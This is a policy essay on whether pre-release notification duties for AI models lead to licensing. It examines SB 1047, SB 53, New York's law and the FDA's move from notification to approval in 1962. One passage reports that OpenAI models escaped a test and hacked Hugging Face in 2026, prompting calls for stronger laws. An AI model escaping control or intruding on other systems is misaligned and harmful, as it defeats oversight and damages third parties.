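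Finally, legislators who can't measure a movement's strength directly tend to judge it by its latest victory. When the House passed the Brady Bill on handgun purchases in 1991, gun-control advocates celebrated the prospect of further wins as much as the bill. A group such as ControlAI, which campaigns for licensing, would look stronger after a notification law passed, even if the law did little. Volokh therefore thinks it can be rational to oppose a modest proposal because of who supports it, though he admits this is distasteful. Critics of AI notification have some grounds for suspicion, since supporters such as Hadfield and colleagues see registration as a possible first step toward licensing. A bill that gives each side something it wants should have less of this effect on legislators, because neither side looks like the winner.

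### Blame and crisis

When officials see a model before release, the public blames them for a hazard they miss but rarely for a needless delay. Suppose an official reads that Heron might help attackers, does nothing, and an attack follows. Journalists will find the memo, and a legislative committee will ask why nobody acted. If the official instead has Heron delayed for six months when it would have been harmless, the loss may be large, but it falls on thousands of customers who never learn what they missed.

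This blame asymmetry gives an official good reason to ask for a stop power, to lean on the developer informally, and to avoid ever saying that a model is safe. It also grows with visibility, because an office that tested a model for two weeks can't plead ignorance as easily as one that received only the model's name and release date. Public fear of AI might push a government toward licensing with or without a visibility duty, but the pressure from blame comes from visibility itself. That makes it perhaps the best argument for premise 1.

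This argument has limits in the case of AI. A company whose model is delayed knows what the delay costs and can complain to the president, so overcaution meets stronger objections than it usually does. After a harmful release, an official who had no power to stop it can also truthfully say so. The blame then shifts to the legislature, which might create a power to stop releases while keeping them lawful by default.

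A crisis can speed all this up. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew largely through emergencies such as the two world wars and the Great Depression. The government took on new powers in each emergency and gave up only some of them afterward, so it entered the next one with more power than it had before the last. Higgs called this a ratchet, and he thought it worked partly because people who had lived under emergency measures came to see them as normal.

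After a major attack carried out with AI, a president or a legislature might forbid developers to release new models without approval. If Higgs's pattern held, part of that rule would survive the emergency. An existing visibility duty would make the rule easier to impose, because the government would already have a list of developers, an office and a set of tests. But the attack could happen without any visibility duty, and officials would still want to respond.

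### How much the duty adds to the risk

Supporting premise 1 requires evidence that a visibility duty makes approval substantially more likely, because approval may have been almost as likely without the duty. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, makes this objection to slippery-slope arguments about American health reform. One law may follow another because the same motives produced both, in which case blocking the first would not have prevented the second. For AI, the obvious common motive is fear of what the models can do.

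Suppose the chance of an approval rule within ten years is 40% with a visibility duty and 30% without one. A critic would be right to say that the chance is 40% under the duty, but the duty accounts for only 10 of those 40 percentage points.

The effect on the decision is larger than it may seem. Give a world with neither visibility nor approval a value of 0. Let lasting visibility be worth *V*, and let approval cost *L*, so that its value is −*L*. With the duty, the expected value is 0.6*V* − 0.4*L*. Without it, the expected value is −0.3*L*. Refusing the duty is better only if

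0.1*L* > 0.6*V*, that is, if *L* > 6*V*.

To justify refusing the duty, approval would have to be more than six times as bad as lasting visibility is good. Ignoring the 30% baseline makes the objection look four times as strong as it is, because someone who considers only the 40% likelihood will compare 0.4*L* with 0.6*V* and refuse the duty once *L* exceeds 1.5*V*.

In general, if *p*₁ is the chance of approval with the duty and *p*₀ the chance without it, refusal is better when (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L* > (1 − *p*₁)*V*. With a baseline of 5% instead of 30%, the critic would need *L* to exceed only about 1.7*V*, which is much easier to believe. Premise 3 of the original argument says that approval is worse than no visibility, which means only that *L* is greater than zero. The conclusion also requires *L* to be large enough compared with *V*, and critics rarely argue for that separately.

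### Whether refusal invites panic

If the duty makes approval less likely, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is negative, and even a determined opponent of licensing should want the duty. Volokh mentions in a footnote that refusing a first step can bring about what its opponents fear. Frazier and Rozenshtein applied this idea to AI in May 2026, days after the White House called off the signing of a draft order on voluntary pre-release review. In their view, the opponents had left the government involved in AI, but through private channels and on case-by-case terms. They expected that when a serious AI-enabled attack came, a White House under great pressure would have to improvise a process. They saw a choice between rules that people could contest now and indiscriminate rules written in a panic.

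Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one, and that officials who help choose which partners get early access gain a way to pick winners. They think the security benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier proposed a similar review period, so Frazier was partly defending his own idea.

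The two effects can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without a visibility duty, there is a 50% chance of a serious incident, and officials require approval in 60% of cases with an incident and 10% of cases without one. The total chance of an approval requirement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. With the duty, suppose early repairs reduce the chance of an incident to 40%, and better-informed officials require approval after only half of incidents. But blame and bureaucracy raise the chance of an approval requirement without an incident from 10% to 25%. The total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25, again 35%.

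In this example, the slope is real, but the critic would still gain nothing by refusing the duty. If approval rules written in a panic are harsher or last longer than those written calmly, *L* is larger without the duty, and the case for refusal is even weaker.

A weakness of this reply is that it depends on officials showing restraint under pressure. After an attack, an orderly review process might channel their response, or it might just give them a faster way to stop releases. Testing might also fail to prevent any incidents, in which case the duty would add to the pressure for licensing in quiet times and do little else. The White House signed a version of the order on June 2, 2026, so the months that followed provide early evidence.

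### What evidence would decide between them

Schauer, as The Incidental Economist quotes him, thought that anyone who makes a slippery-slope claim "must be expected to provide the necessary empirical support." Such support is hard to provide. Volokh planned to illustrate his mechanisms with historical case studies but gave up because it is so difficult to tell whether one law caused another or the later law would have passed anyway. History can still make one of these explanations more believable than the other.

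The timing of escalation is one clue to its cause. Approval rules that appeared in quiet years, after agencies had gradually asked for more documents and time, would favor the critics. If the rules appeared within months of a disaster, the disaster is a better explanation than the earlier duty. And if governments with no visibility duty reacted just as strongly to similar disasters, *p*₀ is high and the duty adds little.

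The legislative record can help distinguish the mechanisms. If agency staff lobbied for an approval requirement and used their own files to make the case, that would be evidence that the agency had gained political power and that the next steps had become easier. If legislators instead complained that officials had known of a danger and could do nothing, the problem may have been that officials lacked the power to stop a release, and a better statute might have prevented the escalation.

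Any count of how often notification rules become licensing systems has to include the rules that never changed. Historians and lobbyists remember the rules that escalated, but hardly anyone writes about a form that companies have filed the same way for fifty years. If nine in ten notification rules stayed as they were, a few famous escalations would be weak evidence that the next rule will lead to licensing.

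For AI, the most useful evidence is whether developers release their models when a review period ends without a government response, or wait for a signal that no law requires.

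## SB 1047 and the critics who called it licensing

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the headings of the drafts, the legislature amended the bill at least nine times before passing it in late August. Critics often attacked a provision that a later version removed, so whether SB 1047 amounted to licensing depends partly on the version.

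### From the April draft to the June certificate

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The duties it imposed depended on whether a model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that it made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

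Before training began, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes other people might make to the model. It had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Earlier drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and required every developer to find out whether it could make one, but the April draft made this optional.

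A developer without the exemption could still train its model, but it first had to secure the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and give the Division a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name tests sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability. The developer also had to follow all applicable guidance from the Division and from NIST, and could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of disaster remained. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

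The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. A court could order the developer to stop or to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines did not require harm or an imminent threat, and could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

None of this required an official's approval. A developer could have trained and released its model even if the Division had never opened the developer's filings. The filings gave the state information access, and the power to seek a court order was a stop power. The Division's guidance came closer to control, because developers had to implement it and their protocols had to meet any further criteria it announced. The Division might have tried to use those criteria to require its own approval, though a court could well have held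 that rules about a document's contents cannot create a permit.

The bill came much closer to licensing in June. By then it covered only models costing more than $100 million in compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that abolished the exemption and placed the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The committee also worried that a duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only oblige a developer to try, so it substituted a flat prohibition. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor accredited by the Division before using a covered model or making it available.

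Under that clause, a developer could not have released a model without an auditor's approval. The auditor would have been a private firm, so a developer refused by one could perhaps have tried another, which is not possible with a government agency. But the state would have decided which firms could give approval. In the same document, the committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That was a fair description of the duties that would apply until 2028, but a poor description of the requirements after that.

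### What the legislature passed

The bill no longer included the certificate when it passed. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, lists the last big round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener made these changes after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models enlarged to nine members.

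The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* as enrolled in September, contained the following duties.

| Duty | Timing | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a redacted safety protocol and send it to the attorney general | Before training | Works as notification |
| Show the attorney general the full protocol and audit reports | On request | Information access |
| Maintain the ability to shut down the model | From before training | Safety duty with no official decision |
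| Test for the risk of critical harm and keep the results | Before release or real internal use | Safety duty with no official decision |
| Do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Always | Prohibition, which courts enforce |
| Send a statement of compliance | Within 30 days after first use or release, then yearly | Notification and information access |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Notification |
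| Hire an independent auditor | Yearly from 2026 | Safety duty that also produces information for the state |

SB 1047 did not give the state the right to test models itself. Its rules did apply to a company's own use of a model for anything beyond training and evaluation. Later state laws regulate such use much more lightly.

Under SB 1047, the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that is ready on day 0, would have sent the attorney general a protocol before training. It could then have released Heron on day 0 without contacting anybody, and would have had to submit a statement by day 30. An attorney general who learned on day 20 that Heron could help a beginner attack a water system would have had to persuade a judge to stop the model. The bill let the attorney general sue for an injunction before any harm had occurred, but Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only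 against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

Of SB 1047's provisions, the ban on releasing a dangerous model most resembles licensing. A license applicant must wait for approval however good its testing is. Under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself and acted on that judgment, though a court could later have found it unreasonable. A cautious developer might still have held back a model because it could not predict how a court would rule. It could have addressed this with better testing, since the bill listed the quality of a developer's investigation among the factors bearing on reasonable care.

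### The claim that the bill already required permission

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made an influential version of this claim in April in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024). He wrote that the bill's basic mechanism was to make developers "guarantee, with extensive documentation and under penalty of perjury", that their models had no hazardous capability. He thought this was very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. If no developer can honestly give such a guarantee, requiring one effectively bans the models.

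Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they began testing it. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers would have to know whether a model was safe before training it, which they could learn only by training it.

The critics described the exemption accurately but misdescribed the bill as a whole. A developer that could not give the guarantee could still train under the ordinary duties, so there was no catch-22. Those duties were also demanding, however, and the committee agreed that asking developers to assess a model that did not yet exist was confusing. The June amendments removed the exemption. In August, Wiener made further changes that left little basis for the claim that developers had to guarantee safety. He removed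 the penalty of perjury, let developers settle on specific tests before deployment instead of before training, and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, which is based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.

Other critics had a more durable complaint, that the bill would discourage open models. Howard (2024) argued this in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. Jeremy Howard runs the research company Answer.AI and wrote fastai, a widely used software library for training models. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats in August, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that big companies would stop publishing their models if the law held them responsible for what others did with those models. She also objected to what she called kill switches.

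Wiener had already dealt with part of this objection. Since June, the shutdown duty had applied only to models and copies under the developer's control, so nobody had to build a switch into weights that others would download. In August he added that anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model would not count as its developer. That protected small companies that build on open models, but it left the original developer answerable for dangerous copies that others could make cheaply. A company that publishes weights can't supervise what happens to them, and its lawyers might have advised against publication even though no official could forbid it. This is a serious objection to the bill's liability rules, but it would apply just as much to a law that gave the government no information about models before release.

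Others objected more broadly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" to a competitive industry. Wiener had rebuked the firm and the startup investor Y Combinator a month earlier in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that innovation and public safety were complementary goals. His allies on the Assembly committee pointed out that the bill applied only to models trained with at least $100 million of compute, and that it mostly required risk assessments developers already claimed to perform.

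### The claim that permission would follow

Ball moved toward a different argument during the summer. The guarantee was being dropped by then, but Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the bill's basic structure had survived every revision. In Ball's account, it still appointed "unelected bureaucrats to set nebulous AI safety 'guidelines'" and still made developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. The first complaint is about what an office with open-ended authority might do later, so it belongs to the slippery-slope objection.

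Anthropic raised the same concern in more detail in a July 2024 letter, offering to support the bill if Wiener shifted it from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to a deterrence model. In pre-harm enforcement, an agency writes detailed safety rules and the state punishes companies for breaking them, even if no harm has occurred. A deterrence model lets companies design their own precautions but makes them pay heavily if those precautions prove inadequate. Anthropic feared that detailed rules would be too rigid because the science of AI safety was still young.

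The August amendments addressed much of this criticism. They limited civil penalties for developers' safety violations to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and they removed the office that was supposed to write the rules. In the final text, developers no longer had to implement official guidance, only to "consider" it. The remaining office could change the compute threshold every year from 2027 but not the $100 million floor, so it could not extend the law to small companies.

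In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) still found "concerning aspects of pre-harm enforcement" in the auditing rules. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains that the Government Operations Agency could now set binding requirements for the private auditors. The agency would tell auditors how to conduct their audits, the auditors would list a developer's failures, and the attorney general could ask for the list. The agency could have influenced safety standards this way without a vote in the legislature. Licensing would then have required one more amendment, to make a favorable audit a condition of release, and an Assembly committee had already drafted that amendment in June.

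The June certificate is the episode's best evidence for the critics' prediction. Legislators who sincerely denied that they were creating a licensing system had written most of one, apparently because a mandatory audit seemed more rigorous than an optional one. But they had dropped the certificate by August. Legislators can reverse a move toward requiring approval when companies, investors and members of Congress are all reading the drafts.

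### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had staunchly opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and compute, when the state might do better to look at the actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also warned against curtailing innovation. He did not base the veto on a finding that SB 1047 was a licensing law.

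It is odd for opponents of regulation to welcome the objection about small models, since a law that met it would cover more companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* against regulating uses instead, because once somebody has carelessly built a dangerous system, rules about what people may do with it are nearly impossible to enforce. In a statement on Wiener's California Senate page, Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with the public's safety.

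### What California and New York enacted instead

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, whose recommendations shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Like SB 1047, it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also provide transparency reports, incident reports and confidential summaries of internal use, so the law imposes duties to notify and inform. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million, but the state does not decide whether the framework is good enough.

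SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, the yearly audit and the board. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes these cuts as concessions needed to pass the law over the tech industry's lobbying. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 without the reservations it had held about SB 1047, and said it had considered the lessons of the earlier bill.

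New York followed a similar path in less time. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended statute has no such ban. It adds an oversight office and a registration requirement, neither of which California has, but registering doesn't require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. Illinois has since enacted a law of its own, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

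Between 2024 and early 2026, state law on frontier models moved away from control over releases. Critics can fairly attribute this to the strong opposition to SB 1047. Even if they are right, the change shows that a state can adopt visibility duties after rejecting stronger ones.

### Pressure to tighten the laws in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers that gap a mistake.

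The narrower SB 53 leaves out incidents that SB 1047 would have covered. SB 53 counts the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested, autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that a break-in at another company fell outside SB 1047's definition.

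OpenAI then asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had previously opposed the law. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors who work inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

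Three days after Newsom's order, Hochul also raised the possibility of a kill switch, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) connects her suggestion to California's lead and to Congress's failure to act. By late November she was promising to make AI regulation a key topic of her next State of the State address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

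These proposals would add to the states' powers, but most would not require government approval. A kill switch is a technical capability, and a law that let officials order its use would give them the power to stop a model. Wider incident reporting would give governments more visibility. The timing also fits a reaction to a crisis better than an agency gradually seeking more power, since New York's office had only just made its first full-time hire. Still, SB 53 gave everyone a statute to amend, which is easier than writing a new one.

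By mid-November neither California nor New York had made release depend on approval. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Moses expects some version of emergency shutdown authority to pass but sees obstacles to anything stricter. New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature declares them urgent, and a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

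The bill's 2024 critics no longer share a position. Anthropic supports disclosure laws, and OpenAI wants California's law to go further. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary of his view, Ball warned after the veto that efforts to over-regulate AI would probably continue. He and Kevin Frazier have since proposed a period of government review before release, so he evidently does not think such review must always lead to licensing.

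Mandatory verification is the proposal that could still prove the critics right. A yearly audit would restore what SB 1047 contained when it passed, but requiring a certificate before each release would bring back the clause of June 2024. California is already building the system that such a clause would need. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029, though neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The criteria for choosing the credentialed auditors are due on May 1, 2027. Once those auditors are working, a legislature that wanted to require certificates would already have people who could issue them.

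## How US drug law moved from notification to approval

American drug law is the clearest case of a notification requirement becoming an approval requirement. From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug filed an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected. From 1962, the company needed the FDA's approval first. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" borrow from the post-1962 system. People who fear that disclosure rules for AI will turn into a requirement for permission can cite the 1962 change as a precedent.

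### A poison that was legal to sell

Before 1938, no official reviewed an ordinary drug before it went on sale. The *Federal Food and Drugs Act* (1906) had made it a misdemeanor to manufacture adulterated or misbranded drugs. But even a lethal drug was lawful if it had the strength its maker professed and an accurate label, the law professor David Cavers explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939). False medical claims were hard to stop because officials had to prove fraud as well as falsity. The government needed ten years and $75,000 to get tuberculosis claims off the label of a product that began as a horse liniment.

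In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. As Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". No law required a safety test. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The unrecovered elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Cavers, writing soon afterward, put the toll at 73 or more and perhaps over 90.

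The FDA could seize the product only because its label falsely called it an elixir. An elixir is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

Congress had already spent years debating a new drug law. Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if one of the earlier bills had passed, and he attributed the final act's review of new drugs to the deaths. Before the act, companies had no duty to tell the government about new drugs. Within a year of the deaths, Congress went from requiring no review to requiring a waiting period, backed by a power to refuse new drugs.

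### What the 1938 Act required

Congress nearly required licensing from the start. In May 1938 the Senate passed, without debate, a bill by Senator Royal Copeland that would have banned interstate shipment of any drug not generally recognized as safe unless the secretary of agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, found it "not unsafe for use". The House version, which became law in June, allowed such a drug to go on sale if the secretary did nothing.

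The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) defined a new drug mainly as one that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the uses on its label. The maker had to submit its safety studies, the drug's composition, a description of how it made the drug, and the proposed label. According to Cavers, the application took effect in 60 days, but the secretary could extend this to 180 days by giving notice. Selling a new drug without an effective application could bring a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and a court could have the stock destroyed.

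To refuse an application, the secretary had to hold a hearing and make a finding, which the company could challenge in court. The secretary could refuse because the safety tests were inadequate, or because there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe, without finding that it was dangerous. So if officials acted in time, the burden of proof was on the maker.

This was a system of deemed approval, which is much stricter than notification. The FDA's history calls it "pre-market approval". The drug case is therefore not an example of a bare disclosure duty, like those in California's SB 53, turning into a licensing requirement.

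### Officials ahead of the statute

Over the next 24 years, the FDA's practice changed more than the basic rule did. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the agency, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter finds that officials were judging whether drugs worked, and holding applications as incomplete, well before Congress told them to do either. On this account, the 1962 amendments partly wrote existing practice into law.

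The 1938 Act required evidence only of safety, but a doctor can hardly judge whether a drug is safe without considering whether it works. A drug that damages the liver may be acceptable if it cures a fatal infection, but not if it does nothing. According to an article on drug regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FDA took effectiveness into account in principle before 1962. The article cites testimony by George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner at the time. Whether the law allowed this was never settled. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a drug could have been "unsafe" before 1962 because it was ineffective.

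The same case suggests that officials applied the effectiveness test unevenly. In the 1950s, applications took effect for seven products made from citrus fruit skins, whose maker recommended them for ailments from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. An expert panel later found no proof that they were effective for any medical use.

Officials had previously gone beyond what their statutes expressly authorized. Cavers mentions that the FDA certified batches of food coloring without statutory authority until the 1938 Act authorized it. This also happened under licensing. Makers of biologics, such as vaccines, had needed a federal license since 1902, and Coleman (2017) finds that the Public Health Service adopted important strategies that the licensing law did not expressly authorize.

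### How Frances Kelsey stretched the clock

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later she received an application from the Merrell company for thalidomide, a sedative that Europeans had been taking since about 1957. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start for a newcomer.

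The agency had twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them part-time. An application took effect if the agency didn't respond, so reviewers got a reminder on day 59. Kelsey understood that one application had slipped through anyway, but companies almost always got an answer instead of going ahead by default. That answer could be that their application was incomplete.

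Kelsey sent Merrell such a letter on November 10, 1960, just as the 60 days ran out. It neither approved nor rejected thalidomide but started a new 60-day period, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Kelsey and her two colleagues on the review, the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama, had all found problems. Many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. Oyama questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals absorbed very little, which might have been why they tolerated large doses.

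Merrell sent more information, and the reviewers found it incomplete again. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety and discovered that its representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. She reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label, but the application remained unapproved.

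On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. The FDA had received Merrell's application nearly fifteen months earlier, more than seven times the statute's 60-day period. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

As in the Heron example, an "incomplete" letter restarted the clock. The act allowed a company to appeal to the courts if its application was refused after a hearing, but an "incomplete" letter was not a refusal, so Merrell had no decision to appeal. Professional custom was the main restraint on reviewers. They had to describe the deficiencies specifically, and Kelsey thought it unsporting to set an application aside and then declare it incomplete at the deadline. She also explained that reviewers wanted to resolve every doubt in advance because withdrawing a drug was tedious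 once its application had taken effect. This gave officials a reason to stretch their power to delay applications.

The delay kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the act exempted drugs that experts were still testing, and Merrell used that exemption to supply more than 1,000 doctors. It told some of them not to bother much about records, and it had given the FDA a list of thirty or forty doctors. Investigators later found about seventeen affected children born in the United States, and Kelsey did not think the count was complete. Roughly half of those cases involved thalidomide from overseas. The drug harmed thousands of newborns abroad, according to *Part III*, another chapter of the FDA's official history.

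### What changed in 1962

Congress had been fighting over drug reform for five or six years when the *Washington Post* reported the thalidomide story in July 1962. Opposition then collapsed, and the Drug Amendments of 1962 became law on October 10.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 days, extendable to 180 | 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees |
| If the FDA misses it | The drug may go on sale | The drug stays off the market |
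| What the maker must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Grounds for refusal | Evidence of danger, inadequate tests, too little information on safety, or poor manufacturing controls | The same, plus too little evidence of effectiveness or a misleading label |
| Tests on people | Exempt if qualified experts run them | The FDA may require animal tests first and reports during the trial, and patients must normally consent |

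The maker now had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which meant adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and testimonials were no longer enough. The FDA's 180-day limit does little to help an applicant, because officials can meet it by offering a hearing. The company then has 30 days to accept, the hearing may begin up to 90 days later, and the decision may take another 90 days after the final briefs.

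Regulations now also give the FDA extra time. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to file, and the 180 days begin only after that.

Reviewers already answered nearly every application, so the new default probably changed practice less than the requirement for controlled studies did. That requirement also applied to drugs whose applications had taken effect since 1938. These drugs counted as approved, but their makers had at least two years to produce evidence of effectiveness or risk losing that approval. The company that sold the fruit-skin products argued that it had escaped the rule by withdrawing its old applications, but the Supreme Court disagreed. AI developers who accept a mild duty today might reasonably worry about having to meet a stricter one later, as these drug companies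 did.

### Filing duty, disaster or staff

The timing suggests that the disasters led Congress to act. It passed laws within a year of the sulfanilamide deaths and within three months of the thalidomide news, after years of argument had failed to produce a law in either case. The main exception is antibiotics. In 1945, without a comparable scandal, Congress began requiring the government to certify certain antibiotics batch by batch, and the 1962 amendments extended this requirement to all antibiotics.

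The thalidomide disaster does not explain why the amendments included a rule on effectiveness. The drug's problem was safety, and the existing system had kept it off the American market. The effectiveness rule came from a reform bill that was already before Congress. The new controls on human trials responded more directly to thalidomide, and Kelsey believed that news of how widely Merrell had distributed the drug got the amendments passed.

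The FDA's staff made a difference too. The filing duty gave the agency a reason to employ chemists, pharmacologists and doctors to read safety data, and Warsh (2018) describes Kelsey as part of a "new wave" of highly educated, specialized government employees. But much of her expertise came from elsewhere. During the war she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their embryos handled quinine, and as an editor at a medical journal she had kept an informal list of authors who submitted poor papers, some of whom later appeared in drug applications. The 1938 Act gave her the power to hold a drug back until she was satisfied.

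The FDA wanted more power even before drug makers had a duty to file with it. In 1937 its commissioner, Walter Campbell, was calling for a law that would require all medicines to be safe, and Copeland consulted the agency constantly while revising his bill.

Critics of visibility duties can find a stronger argument in the agency's reputation, which Carpenter treats as the main source of its power. Holding up thalidomide gave the FDA a popular hero, Kelsey, just as Congress was deciding whether to strengthen the agency. President Kennedy gave her an award in August 1962, and she recalled that Senator Estes Kefauver's group, which was sponsoring the reform bill, had put her name forward at the last minute. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, describes this history as one of regulators who "entrenched and extended their own power." That account is fair but incomplete,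 because a notification duty alone could not have produced the same success. The FDA would have known about thalidomide in September 1960 but been unable to stop its sale, and the public might have been even angrier.

### Thalidomide without the 1938 system

If Congress had passed the 1938 Act without its section on new drugs, Merrell would probably have sold thalidomide in the United States for about a year before the German withdrawal. According to Warsh, the company had five tons of the drug in American warehouses and wanted it in pharmacies for Christmas 1960. Congress would have faced many more injured children, with a reform bill already before it, and would very likely have required some review of new drugs. It might well have gone straight to approval, since vaccines already needed a license, some antibiotics needed certification, and the Senate had voted in 1938 to require a positive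 finding of safety.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Kelsey said other countries later adopted similar rules, but some may have been copying the United States. Britain had no statutory review of ordinary new medicines when thalidomide went on sale there. In 1963 it set up a committee that drug companies agreed to consult, and Parliament made licenses compulsory in the Medicines Act 1968. Britain set up even the voluntary review only after thalidomide had caused harm, although a critic could call the move from voluntary review to licensing in five years another escalation.

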